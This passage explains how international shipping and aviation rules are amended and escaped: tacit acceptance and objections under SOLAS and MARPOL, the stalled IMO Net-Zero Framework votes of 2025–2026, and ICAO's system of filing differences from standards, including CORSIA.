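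MARPOL also gives a reluctant government a softer way to stay out of an annex amendment. At any time before the amendment enters into force, a party can notify IMO that it will be bound only if it expressly approves. Its silence then no longer counts as acceptance.

IMO's committees can adjust some details without any objection period. For example, MARPOL requires ships to carry an energy efficiency plan that takes account of IMO's guidelines. The Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted guidelines for these plans in 2022, amended them in March 2024 and replaced them that October, each time by its own resolution. The guidelines are not themselves binding, but a shipowner who ignored them would have trouble showing that its plan met the binding rule.

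### Who could block a change

SOLAS has more than 167 parties, which register 99% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* (Abashidze, 2025). With 168 parties, at least 56 would have to be present for a vote, and if exactly 56 came and all of them voted, 38 could adopt an amendment. It would then take effect unless at least 57 governments objected, or unless the objectors registered at least half of the world's tonnage.

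Opponents have a much better chance of stopping an amendment at the vote than afterwards. If 100 parties vote, 34 votes against defeat it. If only 33 vote against, it passes, and to block it those 33 would then need written objections from 24 more governments, all of which either voted for it or did not vote. Governments that fought over the shipping carbon rules of 2025 and 2026 concentrated on adoption.

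In the committee every party has one vote, while the tonnage test gives weight to the size of each country's fleet. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have three votes between them, but in recent years they have registered more than 40% of the world's tonnage. If Singapore and Malta joined them, the five governments could block an amendment that every other party supported.

A ship's tonnage counts for the country whose flag it flies, regardless of who owns it. Most ships registered in Liberia and Panama belong to foreign companies that pay to register there. The United States registers only about 1% of world tonnage, so it has almost no blocking power under this test, despite its importance as a market and naval power. A government that judged the procedure by its own power to block unwelcome rules would care more about the size of its registered fleet than the size of its economy.

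No SOLAS amendment seems to have ever failed because of objections. The thresholds may still influence what the committee adopts, since its members know that a rule opposed by the largest registries could fail later. It is hard to tell how much this matters, as with the threat of a vote under the Montreal Protocol.

### What an objector gains

A government that objects in time is not bound by the new rule. The Polish legal article *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)* questions whether lawyers should call this "contracting out", since the deadline for objecting passes before the amendment enters into force, when there is not yet any obligation to leave. The right to object is the most attractive part of the procedure for a government worried about its sovereignty, because a majority cannot impose a rule on a government that objects by the deadline.

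A state's objection to a SOLAS amendment helps its ships much less in practice than in law. A ship normally proves that it meets SOLAS by carrying certificates from its flag state, the country where it is registered. Foreign ports accept these unless inspectors have clear grounds for doubting them. Under Article VIII(d)(i), parties that have accepted an amendment need not recognise an objecting state's certificates on matters the amendment covers, but they must still recognise its certificates on other matters.

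Suppose a flag state objects to a new standard for fire detection on tankers. One of its tankers arrives in a country that has accepted the standard, carrying a certificate that its detectors meet the old standard. The port's inspectors don't have to accept the certificate as proof and can check the detectors themselves. If they find the ship unsafe, they can detain it until, in the words of SOLAS, it "can proceed to sea without danger to the passengers or the crew".

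MARPOL is more explicit, treating a party that has refused an amendment as a non-party for the purposes of that amendment. Parties must apply the treaty's requirements to non-parties' ships as far as necessary to ensure that those ships receive "no more favourable treatment". The objector has no duty to apply the rule to its own fleet, but a port can apply it to any of that fleet's ships that call there.

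An objection therefore protects a ship only on routes between ports that don't apply the rule. That might satisfy a government with mostly coastal shipping, but it would not satisfy a large international registry, because its customers need to call at ports almost anywhere and can switch flags if theirs causes delays.

A government that needs more time does better to claim the one-year exemption, because other parties must continue to recognise its certificates.

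| Government's response | Does the new rule bind it? | Must other parties recognise its certificates on the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Yes, from entry into force | Yes |
| Claims an exemption | Yes, after a delay of up to a year, or longer if the committee allowed it | Yes |
| Objects in time | No, unless it withdraws the objection | No |

When France approved SOLAS, it declared that the loss of recognition under Article VIII(d)(i) was contrary to international law and that it would not recognise the provision's use against French ships. It presumably thought that a state should not be penalised for using a right that the same article gives it. But it did not consider this a reason to stay out of the treaty.

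Article VIII(d)(i) lets a port state disregard an objector's certificates but doesn't require it to. IMO has no power to enforce its treaties, so the pressure on an objector depends on how many ports inspect and how thoroughly. European and North Atlantic countries coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. A ship that trades mainly where inspections are rare faces less pressure.

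On a broad reading, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea would bind a state even to an amendment it had objected to. Parties to the convention must ensure that their ships conform to generally accepted international rules on safety, and Abashidze argues that SOLAS and MARPOL qualify because so many states have ratified them. The broad reading is hard to reconcile with Article VIII of SOLAS, which expressly allows objections, and a newly adopted amendment might not be generally accepted yet. The argument looks stronger for older rules that nearly every state applies, and it would not bind the United States, which is not a party to the Law of the Sea convention.

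### How often governments object

Governments seldom use their right to object. Bélanger and Morin count 58 amendments to SOLAS in their treaty survey. i-law's list, which runs from 1981 to May 2018, also has 58 entries, though four resolutions appear twice. The parties adopted at least one set of changes every year from 1988 onwards, except 1993. The list records one objection and two delays.

The United Kingdom made the objection in December 1993, about four months before the acceptance period closed around the start of April 1994. It objected to one of two sets of amendments from April 1992, and that set still took effect for the other parties on 1 October 1994.

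Egypt and Panama took the milder course of delaying. Egypt began applying the December 1992 amendments on 1 October 1995, a year after most other parties. Panama claimed a year's exemption, until January 1997, from a regulation on the private organisations that survey ships for governments. It then had the world's largest ship registry and relied on such organisations for much of its inspection work, so it had a practical reason to want more time.

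i-law may not have noted every objection, and three notes in almost forty years should be read as a minimum. Even several times that number would be small, given that each amendment offers every party a chance to object.

The clearest case of a powerful state opting out arose under MARPOL. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the US Congress required double hulls for tankers in American waters. In 1992 the MARPOL parties adopted rules on tanker hulls that allowed an alternative design, which American law did not. The United States notified IMO that the new rules would not bind it without its express approval, and it kept applying its own law to foreign tankers in its ports. Opting out caused the United States few problems because its own standard was stricter in the main respect. A government that wanted laxer rules would have had trouble sending its tankers to foreign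 ports.

The small number of objections does not mean that governments agree with every rule. A government that dislikes a rule can accept it by staying silent and then neglect to enforce it on its own ships, which attracts less attention than a formal objection. When China signed SOLAS, for example, it stated that it would "rationally" implement the fire rules for tankers and passenger ships "in conformity with the conditions of China". Port inspections catch some of this neglect, because an inspector with clear grounds for doubt can check a ship itself, whatever its flag, instead of relying on its certificate.

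### Governments that miss the deadline

Critics of tacit acceptance argue that it favours governments with large maritime departments. A small administration may have only a few officials to read every proposal, ask shipowners about the cost and send an objection on time. Abashidze reports the criticism that such a state can become bound by a rule that harms its interests because it failed to object through oversight. Under explicit acceptance, a state that overlooked the rule would not be bound by it.

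The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026) collects 17 resolutions that took effect on 1 January 2026. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted 15 of them between November 2022 and May 2024, and at least one of the other two contains only guidelines. The British government presented the collection to Parliament in June 2026, five months after the changes took effect. Papers in this series record changes already in force, so ministers may have told Parliament about some of them earlier, but the changes did not have to wait for its approval.

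Abashidze replies that the procedure balances effective decisions with respect for sovereignty, and cites International Court of Justice judgments from 1969 and 1974 to argue that silence can sometimes count as consent. The 1969 judgment is weak support, because the court declined to find that West Germany had accepted a treaty rule through its conduct. A better answer is that each government agreed to Article VIII when it joined SOLAS, so it knew in advance what its silence would mean.

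Governments also have at least two years to notice a change. They receive a proposal at least six months before the committee considers it, then have at least a year to object and six more months to claim an exemption. If IMO or neighbouring states helped administrations read the proposals, that would answer much of the criticism without changing the rule.

Article VIII gives a government that stayed silent no way to object after the deadline, although a government that did object can withdraw its objection at any time. The silent government can ask the other parties to amend the rule again, or it can leave SOLAS by giving a year's notice once it has been a party for five years. If it left, its ships would lose recognition of all their SOLAS certificates, so no government is likely to leave over one unwelcome rule.

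Silence can commit a government to more than the cost of new equipment. IMO used to audit how well governments carried out its treaties only when they volunteered. In 2014 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted a new SOLAS chapter, XIII, which made the audits compulsory from 1 January 2016. Any government that had not objected in time, for whatever reason, had agreed to let outside auditors examine its maritime administration.

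## Why were the shipping carbon rules of 2025 and 2026 not adopted?

Governments can accept a MARPOL amendment by not objecting to it, but only after two-thirds of the parties voting have adopted it. In October 2025 governments met in London to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, but postponed the decision for a year. In December 2026 they postponed it again, so no government has yet had to decide whether to object.

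### A fuel standard with a charge

The proposed rules, called the Net-Zero Framework, would limit greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, counting emissions from producing the fuel as well as burning it. They would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of shipping's emissions, according to the IMO.

Each ship would have two targets that tighten over time. The looser one would require a cut of 4% in 2028 and 30% in 2035, and the stricter one 17% and 43% (Gabbatiss, 2025, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*). Owners would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser target and $100 a tonne for emissions between the two. Owners who kept burning ordinary fuel and bought no credits from cleaner ships would therefore pay an average of about $28 per tonne emitted in 2028, and about $127 in 2035 if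 the prices stayed the same.

Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the charge to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. The money would go into an IMO fund, which would reward ships using very clean fuels and help developing countries with the transition. Governments drafted these rules as a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution from ships.

### Approved in April, adjourned in October

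IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft in April 2025, which allowed IMO to circulate it for adoption that autumn. IMO committees usually work by consensus, but Saudi Arabia called for a vote and lost it by 63 to 16. China, India, Brazil and the European Union's members voted in favour, and Russia and the United Arab Emirates joined Saudi Arabia against. Another 24 or 25 countries abstained (sources differ), including Pacific island states that had wanted a levy on every tonne of emissions. The United States had left the talks midway through the week, calling the plans for a carbon price "blatantly unfair".

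Abstentions don't count towards the two-thirds majority needed for adoption, so a repeat of the April vote in October would have passed the rules easily, with 80%. But the April vote was only to circulate the draft, which commits a government to very little. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, called the April support "less than impressive" because so many states with strong views had abstained (BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025)).

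The United States campaigned against the rules. In August, four members of President Trump's cabinet said in a joint statement that they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if other IMO members failed to support them (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Four days before the October session, the US government said it was considering visa restrictions and other measures against countries that backed the charge (Mcarthur, 2025, *US Rejects UN’s Global Carbon Tax Proposal*). American officials also threatened tariffs and levies, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Is Strong-Arming the World to Keep It Using Fossil Fuels* (2025).

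The committee met in an extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October. On the last day it was due to vote on a proposal to change the acceptance procedure and then on the rules themselves. It held neither vote, because a motion by Saudi Arabia to adjourn the session for a year passed. The vote was 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to CIMAC (2025), an association of engine makers. The motion needed only a simple majority, 54 of the 106 votes cast.

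Brazil argued that adjourning amounted to "saying no to the measures", since delegates would have to rewrite every date in the text, Lloyd's List reported. Brazil was largely right, because the draft required ships to start monitoring their emissions on 1 January 2028, which left no room for a year's delay. Once governments had to reopen the text to change the dates, they could also renegotiate the rest.

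ENGINE's *Ambition won't be enough* (2026), an article on a marine fuel news site, compares the two votes. Fifteen countries that had voted for the draft in April voted in October to postpone it, including China, India, Panama and Türkiye. Another ten that had voted for it in April abstained in October, including Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea. If the 15 had voted against adoption and the ten had abstained, with all other April votes unchanged, the result would have been 38 to 31, or 55% in favor.

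The October vote on adjournment is an imperfect guide to how a vote on adoption would have gone. Any IMO member on the committee could apparently vote on adjournment, but only the parties to Annex VI, of which there were about 108, can vote to amend it. So at least 19 or so of the 127 delegations that voted or abstained could not have voted on the rules. Even if all of these had voted to adjourn, removing them would leave 49 votes against adjournment and 38 for it. The rules would still have fallen short of a two-thirds majority unless many of those 38 had abstained or changed sides.

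### The proposal to require explicit acceptance

On the second day of the October session, the United States asked the committee to require explicit acceptance for this amendment. MARPOL allows the committee to do this, but supporters of the Net-Zero Framework said that no one had questioned tacit acceptance until then.

The change would have reversed the effect of inaction. With 108 parties, the two procedures compare as follows.

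| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| What a government must do to accept | Nothing | Notify IMO formally |
| How many parties could block the rules | 36, by objecting in writing within ten months | 37, by doing nothing |
| How much world tonnage could block them | Half, by objecting | More than half, by doing nothing |
| When the rules would take effect | 16 months after adoption | Unknown |

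The tonnage test would have given a few ship registries a lot of power. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have 46.5% of the world's tonnage, by a measure slightly different from MARPOL's. States outside Annex VI have about 3% more, which would have counted towards world tonnage under explicit acceptance even though those states could not have accepted the rules. If the three registries had done nothing, one or two states with smaller fleets could probably have kept the rules from ever taking effect by doing nothing too.

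The opponents' better argument was that the rules went beyond the usual subjects of MARPOL amendments, such as engines, fuels and record-keeping. While the rules were being written, several states said that a charge and a fund were outside the convention's scope. BIMCO, which wanted to keep tacit acceptance, agreed that the framework was "not a small adjustment to MARPOL" and said it called for fuels that were scarce and likely to be very expensive. A government might reasonably want its parliament to approve a scheme that collects billions of dollars a year. The United States also argued that members were too divided to use the faster tacit procedure, and accused supporters of using it to "stifle debate" (Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*).

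Supporters replied that IMO had used tacit acceptance for more than 50 years and that an exception could hamper later rules. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and IMO's record with its early treaties supports this. IMO's lawyers had advised that MARPOL's parties could decide to include a charge in it. The United States said its proposal would not affect IMO's timetable, but this is hard to believe because the text had fixed dates that assumed entry into force in 2027. BIMCO pointed out that, under explicit acceptance, some requirements might have come into force after ships were supposed to meet them.

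The committee's chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, said that most speakers wanted to keep the usual procedure. According to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry, he sent the question to a drafting group, which left both options in the text. The full committee adjourned before reviewing the group's work, so it neither accepted nor rejected the proposal.

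### A year of talks, then an outline

The committee met again from 27 April to 1 May 2026. Nearly 100 delegations spoke, and 59 countries accepted the April 2025 text as the basis for further work, by the count in UCL Shipping and Oceans Research Group (2026), *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. Another 24 supported an alternative from Argentina and others, which had a fuel standard but no charge or fund, and seven supported a Japanese proposal. If these 90 countries had voted, with the backers of the alternatives opposing the April 2025 text, it would have been one vote short of two-thirds. This is only a rough guide, because 25 countries that had taken sides in October did not take a position this time.

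The committee also set up a working group and let members propose new amendments to the draft. At the group's first meeting, in September, the United States and several oil-producing countries tried to weaken the framework, but it remained largely intact (Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*).

The November meeting went worse and closed without an agreed text. Japan and Singapore led informal talks and summarized them, but some states objected to giving the summary formal status (Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026)). Several delegations now argued that any compulsory payment fell outside the scope of Annex VI. This objection was more serious than the one about acceptance because it would rule out a charge under the annex whichever procedure the committee chose.

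IMO had set aside Friday 4 December for the adjourned extraordinary session to resume and vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that on the Monday, the regular committee extended its own meeting through that Friday. This ruled out a vote, because IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption at the extraordinary session, not the regular one.

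The committee ended the week with a three-page outline for a new text. The outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two at some later date, and gives no figures for the targets. It also includes a proposal from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq to let shipping companies invest in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that a company might profit from missing its target, because those investments could earn a return.

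Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, and the first compliance period would start in January 2030. Governments will negotiate the new text at a one-day session on 8 April 2027. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that the committee meets again in October 2027 and might resume the extraordinary session the following week.

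IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He said that forcing the issue at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on guidelines and on how to verify emissions (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The Montreal Protocol's parties were also reluctant to vote, although it is less clear that the supporters would have won at IMO.

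### Was it the procedure, the content or the pressure?

IMO's procedure still worked for a less controversial change to Annex VI, which set stricter limits on sulphur and nitrogen pollution in the North-East Atlantic. The change was part of the October 2025 draft text, but the committee adopted it separately in spring 2026, and it enters into force on 1 September 2027 (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)). That is 16 months after adoption, the shortest time that tacit acceptance allows. The Net-Zero Framework was meant for the same annex and procedure, and it would have needed the two-thirds majority it lacked even under explicit acceptance.

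Tacit acceptance probably made opponents fight harder to prevent adoption, because an adopted amendment is much harder to block. The United States could have opted out, but that would have helped it little, because few ships fly its flag and foreign ships would still have passed the cost of the charge on to American trade. It could avoid that cost only by stopping the rules for everyone.

The adjournment motion also helped the opponents because a government that had backed the rules in April could vote for a delay without openly rejecting them. Many of the countries that had been negative that week were back negotiating details of the fund and the rewards a few days later, according to UCL researchers quoted in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions*. The motion's lower threshold did not help the opponents. If 106 parties had voted on adoption, 36 votes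 against would have defeated the rules, fewer than the 54 needed to adjourn.

Countries disagreed throughout about the content of the rules, above all the charge. Argentina's alternative left the charge out, the United States proposed voluntary rewards instead, and the financial terms were still the main sticking point in December 2026. Even the Pacific islands, natural supporters of a charge, had abstained in April 2025 because they considered this one too weak. But the main terms were the same in October as in April, so the terms alone cannot explain why 25 countries moved away from the rules in six months. Some may have looked more closely once the decision was about to bind them.

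The American campaign fits the timing much better. In April, with the United States absent for the final vote, the draft won 80% of the votes cast. In October, after months of threats, a motion to adjourn blocked it. Dominguez said the tactics used then were not typical of IMO (AFP's *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize* (2025)). The UCL researchers thought American and Saudi pressure was central, but found the whole shift hard to explain. China and India both voted for delay, though they are less exposed to visa threats than a small registry state. China also seemed to favour explicit acceptance, which suggests it had reservations of its own.

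US pressure continued in 2026. The Maritime Executive cites a Financial Times report that Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework. Only five of the 57 countries that had voted to adjourn returned to the April 2025 text that spring, and large flag states had joined the opposition by December. US pressure probably decided the October 2025 vote, but it could do so only because many governments were weakly committed to a charge that others strongly opposed, and a year of talks did not change that.

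## What does a country gain and owe when it files a difference from an aviation standard?

A government that dislikes an aviation standard has an easier way out than the opponents of the shipping charge had. It can notify ICAO that its own rules or practice differ, and the standard then does not bind it on that point. But ICAO tells every other member about the difference, and those members may turn away the country's aircraft or pilots if its rules fall below the standard.

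The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, or Chicago Convention, founded ICAO. Almost every country is a party to it, and delegations from up to 193 states can attend ICAO's assembly (Canivet and Parolini 2025, World Economic Forum).

### How 24 states can set a standard for 193

Article 37 commits each member to help secure "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in rules on aircraft, crews and airways. For this purpose, it provides for ICAO to adopt standards on subjects such as airports, pilots' licences and accident investigation, and on any other matter that concerns the safety, regularity or efficiency of air navigation. The standards fill 19 annexes, which, unlike those of the Montreal Protocol, are called annexes only for convenience. ICAO can change them without amending the treaty.

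The ICAO Council, made up of 36 states that the assembly elects every three years, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. This means 24 states, about an eighth of ICAO's membership, can set a standard for everyone. Other governments should normally have at least three months to comment on a draft before the Council votes.

Under Article 90, the standard then takes effect unless a majority of members, currently 97, register their disapproval within a set period, usually about three months. Blocking a standard is therefore much harder than blocking a SOLAS amendment.

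The standards for aviation's carbon scheme began to apply about six months after they were adopted. Under the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), airlines buy credits to offset growth in the sector's international emissions. The ICAO Council adopted the standards on 27 June 2018, and the first requirements applied from 1 January 2019. In ICAO's *Adoption of the First Edition of Annex 16, Volume IV* (2018), a letter to governments dated 20 July, the Secretary General gave them until 22 October to disapprove and said that she would take no reply to mean no disapproval. They had until 1 December to report differences. The process was quicker than a Montreal Protocol adjustment usually is, and much quicker than an IMO amendment.

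No majority had ever blocked a standard up to the end of 2013, according to *Regional aviation safety organisations* (Ratajczyk, 2014), a doctoral thesis on air safety law. Ratajczyk takes this as proof that ICAO settles major controversies before a proposal reaches the Council. The right to file a difference probably explains it at least as well, because a government that can excuse itself by filing a form has little reason to find 96 allies against a standard.

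### What the notice requires

Under Article 38, a state must notify ICAO if it finds it "impracticable" to comply with a standard or thinks it needs a different rule. The state decides this itself, without approval from ICAO or other members, and its notice does not expire.

ICAO asks governments for more than the treaty requires. Its form has spaces for the reasons for the difference and the date by which the government plans to comply, and ICAO also asks governments to keep old notices up to date. But no ICAO body reviews the reasons, and a government can keep its difference without naming a date. The United States did not have this freedom with its methyl bromide exemptions under the Montreal Protocol.

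A government that votes to disapprove a standard under Article 90 and is outvoted must still file a separate notice of difference under Article 38. Otherwise the standard binds it, because ICAO describes standards in its letters as having "conditional binding force", which lasts only while a state has notified no difference.

The notice has a deadline, though a weak one. Article 38 asks for "immediate" notification of any difference. When ICAO's Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules must say so, or say what it intends to do, within 60 days of the adoption. Governments can treat this deadline loosely, as those in the European Union did with CORSIA. ICAO's Council amended the CORSIA standards in March 2023, so notices were due by the end of May. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2090* (2025) set out what EU countries should file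 and gave them until December 2025. They had waited for the EU to finish its own legislation. Their notices from 2018 were still on file, but on a strict reading the new ones came two and a half years late, apparently without any penalty.

A state can also file a difference with ICAO at any time after a standard has taken effect, if it later changes its own law. IMO's deadline for objecting, by contrast, is final. Formally, this makes an ICAO standard the easiest of the three kinds of limit to escape.

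A state that files a difference often mainly gains time. In a paper for ICAO's 2022 assembly, the United States complained that the world could not meet the starting dates of some standards, including those for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders and automatic tracking of aircraft in distress. Before any airline could comply, manufacturers had to design the equipment and regulators had to write rules for it. ICAO can move such a date only by amending the standard again, but a state that files a difference can take the extra time without waiting for an amendment.

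### Standards, recommendations and stricter rules

The treaty requires governments to report differences from standards but not from recommended practices, though ICAO's assembly urges them to report those too. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a Council paper from 2013, defines a standard as a specification whose uniform application is "necessary" for safety or regularity, and to which members "will conform". A recommended practice is "desirable", and members "will endeavour to conform" to it. The United States suggested in 2022 that ICAO could issue some new rules as recommended practices first and turn them into standards once governments had tried them.

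A state must notify ICAO even when its rule is stricter than the standard. ICAO sorts differences into three categories: A for a more demanding national rule, B for one that reaches the same goal by other means, and C for one that is less protective or only partly in place. The main purpose of notification is to warn people. If a country paints its runways differently from the ICAO pattern, a foreign crew needs to know before landing, whichever pattern is better.

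Governments choose the category themselves, and the choice can be hard. A former president of ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, which prepares the standards, told Ratajczyk that Spain, France and the United Kingdom all had to classify an EU rule on air operations that differed from an ICAO standard. One thought the rule was stricter than the standard, one thought it was laxer, and one thought it was merely different.

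States cannot file differences from the rules of the air over the high seas. Article 12 makes the rules established under the convention binding there, so an aircraft crossing the middle of the Atlantic must follow ICAO's rules even if its own government objects. No state has sovereignty there, so no national rule could replace ICAO's. For this one subject, 24 members of the Council can make law for every airline, and a state that disagrees with a rule can avoid it only by gathering a majority against the rule or leaving the convention.

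A state also cannot file a difference from the treaty itself. It must issue or validate airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences, and it must investigate accidents, because these duties are in the treaty's articles, not in a standard.

### What other states may do

Filing a difference releases a state from the standard but doesn't oblige other states to accept the result. Article 33 requires members to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the rules behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards".

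Under Article 39, an aircraft's certificate or a pilot's licence must record any respect in which the aircraft or pilot falls short of the international standard. Under Article 40, that aircraft or pilot cannot take part in international flying without permission from each state whose territory they enter. A manual quoted in ICAO training slides makes the airline or licence holder responsible for getting that permission, although their government may request blanket permission for all of them.

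A country that sets stricter licensing standards than ICAO's may apply them to its own pilots, but it must still accept foreign pilots whose licences meet ICAO's minimum. It can, however, apply its general flight rules to every aircraft in its airspace.

| National rule | Must the state notify ICAO? | Must other states recognise its certificates? |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the standard | No | Yes |
| Stricter than the standard | Yes | Yes |
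| Laxer, with a notice filed | Yes | No |
| Laxer, with no notice filed | Yes, so it is breaking the treaty | No, but they may not know |

As with an objection to a shipping rule, the difference protects a country's operators at home but leaves them exposed abroad. A purely domestic airline loses nothing, while the difference may be useless to an airline that depends on international routes.

### British pilots over sixty

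ICAO once set an age limit of 60 for airline pilots on international flights, but Britain allowed some older pilots to fly. Because this difference made British practice laxer than the standard, Article 33 no longer obliged other countries to recognise those pilots' licences for international flights.

Most governments could ignore this, but France kept strictly to the limit of 60. Ratajczyk, citing his interview with the former commission president, reports that France sometimes refused to let British operators fly in its airspace if one of the pilots was over 60. A British airline flying to Spain would then have had to put a younger pilot on the route, get French permission or go around France. Britain's difference was valid, and both countries were acting within their rights.

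In 2006 ICAO raised the age limit to 65 for flights with two pilots, at first on condition that the other pilot was under 60. A British captain of 62 could then meet the international minimum, and Article 33 required France to recognise the licence. The difference therefore put British captains at a disadvantage only until the standard changed, and only on flights through countries that chose to enforce it.

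At ICAO's 2025 assembly, members discussed raising the age limit for international airline pilots from 65 to 67 but kept it at 65. ICAO said that the medical science was inconclusive, according to AirlineGeeks' *Unanimous Support for CORSIA at ICAO General Assembly* (2025). A country that now lets its airline pilots fly internationally until 67 would be exceeding the international limit, as Britain once did.

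### Most states did not keep track of their differences

Other governments can react to a difference only if they know about it. Under Article 38, they are entitled to presume that a state complies in full if it has filed nothing, and lawyers generally regard a failure to notify as a breach of the treaty. ICAO's records suggest the presumption is often wrong.

ICAO audits its members' safety oversight through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. Among other things, auditors ask whether a state has a procedure for finding and notifying differences, and check what it did after the last amendment arrived. Ratajczyk writes that by the end of 2013, over 70% of ICAO's member states had not set up or put into practice such a procedure. This is the best-known figure on the subject, but it rests on less evidence than its use suggests. It comes from his 2014 interview with an official of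 the European Union's aviation safety agency, who was describing a situation that had barely changed since ICAO staff presented it in 2011. The figure covers the 191 states that were members at the time, and measures whether they had a working procedure, not how many standards they broke.

Other results from the same period point the same way.

- Between April 2005 and August 2010, ICAO audited 165 states, which had to fill in checklists comparing their rules with the standards. They properly completed only 49% of the entries. The rest were blank or inadequate.
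- About 76% of states did not publish their significant differences in the national handbook that pilots and airlines consult, although an ICAO standard requires it.
- Some 52% of audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved, according to ICAO's 2013 paper.

In that paper the Council called the state of notification "far from satisfactory". It blamed a lack of procedures and trained people, frequent amendments that governments struggled to keep up with, and ambiguous standards. In some cases ICAO itself took an average of 22 months, and as long as 45, to publish the differences that states had reported. These delays may have given governments less reason to file on time.

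The scale of the task explains part of this. ICAO's safety and environment annexes contain over ten thousand standards and recommended practices. If each of 191 states checked its law and practice against all of them, they would produce nearly two million entries. Many states have only a small aviation authority to do the work.

ICAO introduced an electronic filing system in 2011 to speed up the process, but by the end of 2013 only 38 states had said they would use it for their formal notices. ICAO's later papers on the subject mostly repeat the complaint without giving a percentage comparable to the 70% figure, which is now more than a decade old. Its 2018 letter on CORSIA still described the timeliness of notices as "not entirely satisfactory", and the resolution before members in 2022 noted that many of them had difficulty meeting their obligations. The position has probably improved as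 more states file electronically, but it is unclear by how much.

### The American and European restrictions

ICAO cannot ground an airline. Most of the pressure on a state with weak oversight comes from authorities in the large aviation markets, who developed their own controls because they did not trust ICAO's.

The US aviation regulator judges whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to ICAO standards, through its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme. If a government does not, its airlines cannot add services to the United States. Mexico lost its full rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, so its airlines could not open new American routes for more than two years. The European Union keeps a list of airlines banned from its airspace for safety reasons, under a 2005 regulation. The list can cover every airline that a government supervises.

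These measures depend on what a country does, not on what it has filed. A government that says nothing about its failings can still lose access to both markets if inspectors find them. This partly makes up for differences that countries fail to report under Article 38, at least for countries whose airlines want to fly to America or Europe. A small state that worries about a large one's standards has the same legal rights but much less to threaten with.

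Large markets are also limited in what they can require of foreign airlines. Many of them, including China, Australia and Canada, require foreign airlines to get a safety authorisation before flying in. When the EU's safety agency drafted its version, it proposed requirements beyond ICAO's standards, but dropped them after airlines objected that they did not respect the Chicago Convention.

### Differences over aviation's carbon scheme

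CORSIA tested the procedure when governments disagreed about the rule itself, not just about how soon they could meet it. The scheme legally binds airlines only once a government has put the standards into national law. The consultancy Climate Focus (2026) describes the standards as working on a "comply or notify differences" model.

Several large states objected early to ICAO's resolutions on the scheme, rather than to the standards. A state that enters a reservation to an assembly resolution identifies the paragraphs it disagrees with and keeps the right not to carry them out, according to the research group ICCT (2021). Such a reservation is in effect a threat to file a difference later. In 2016 India challenged the formulas for exempting countries, and China questioned ICAO's authority. According to ICAO's published list, in 2019 China entered reservations to the title and 14 operative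 paragraphs of the CORSIA resolution, and India to eight. China's delegation told ICAO that it opposed adopting the resolution "without discussions and negotiations".

These states did not need to carry out the threat on offsetting, because the scheme's first two phases, from 2021 to 2026, were voluntary, and a state that volunteered could leave with six months' notice. China, India and Russia stayed out. Unearthed's *China opts out of UN's aviation emissions pilot deal* reported in 2018 that China denied having joined the first phase, although ICAO's website listed it as a participant.

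The scheme's second phase begins in 2027 and no longer relies on volunteers, so a large aviation state that doesn't want to take part would have to file a difference or break the standard. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026) counts 134 participating states from 2027, up from 88 in 2021. Opposition seems to have softened. ICAO (2025) reported that no state filed a reservation to the climate and CORSIA resolutions during the 2025 assembly, and the industry group ATAG read China's statement there as much more open to the scheme.

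The EU, which supports CORSIA, has made the clearest use of Article 38 to depart from it. It already had its own carbon market for flights within Europe, and in 2018 and 2025 its governments agreed common differences for each member state to file. Under the most important of the four differences agreed in 2025, airlines meet their CORSIA obligations on flights within the European Economic Area, and between it and Switzerland or the United Kingdom, by surrendering allowances in the European markets instead of buying CORSIA credits. The EU classed this difference as category A, meaning stricter than the standard.

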